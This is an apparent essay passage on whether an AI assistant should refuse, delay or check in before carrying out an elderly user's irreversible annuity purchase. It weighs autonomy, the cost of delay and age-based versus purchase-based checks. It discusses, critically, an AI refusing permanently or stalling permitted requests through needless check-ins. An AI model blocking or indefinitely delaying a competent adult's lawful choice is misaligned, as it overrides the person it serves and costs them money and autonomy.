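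Preserving empowerment is a reasonable reason to wait while someone checks the person's consent, but a poor reason to refuse permanently. Once an independent adviser has explained the annuity and the person still wants it, the assistant should buy it, even though the purchase reduces their options. A rule to obey requests to stop would also have to take priority over the empowerment objective.

### What caution costs

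Some philosophers who follow Kant hold that overruling an adult for their own good treats them as a mere means to that good, even if their decision is foolish. Declining to help is milder than overruling them if they can easily buy the annuity elsewhere, but if the assistant controls all their accounts, declining is close to forbidding the purchase.

Delay also does harm, since an 88-year-old who waits six months for an adviser may lose a noticeable share of the total income they would have received. If the loss from checking in the worked example were 5 instead of 1, the check would be worth making only when p was between about 0.69 and 0.79. At a loss of 6 or more, it would never be better than both alternatives. A simple check that someone can arrange within days therefore protects more people than a thorough one that takes months.

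Anthropic counts needless check-ins and excessive caution about financial questions as failures, and holds that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. Asking too often also makes users less attentive to the checks. Valente would adjust oversight to each user's circumstances, such as their available attention and comfort with technology. That could spare confident users some questions, but the system would again be judging the person. If it used age as a guide, it might question a sharp 80-year-old about every purchase while letting a careless 40-year-old buy anything. Basing the checks on the purchase would be fairer, because anyone spending most of their savings on something irreversible would get the same second opinion.
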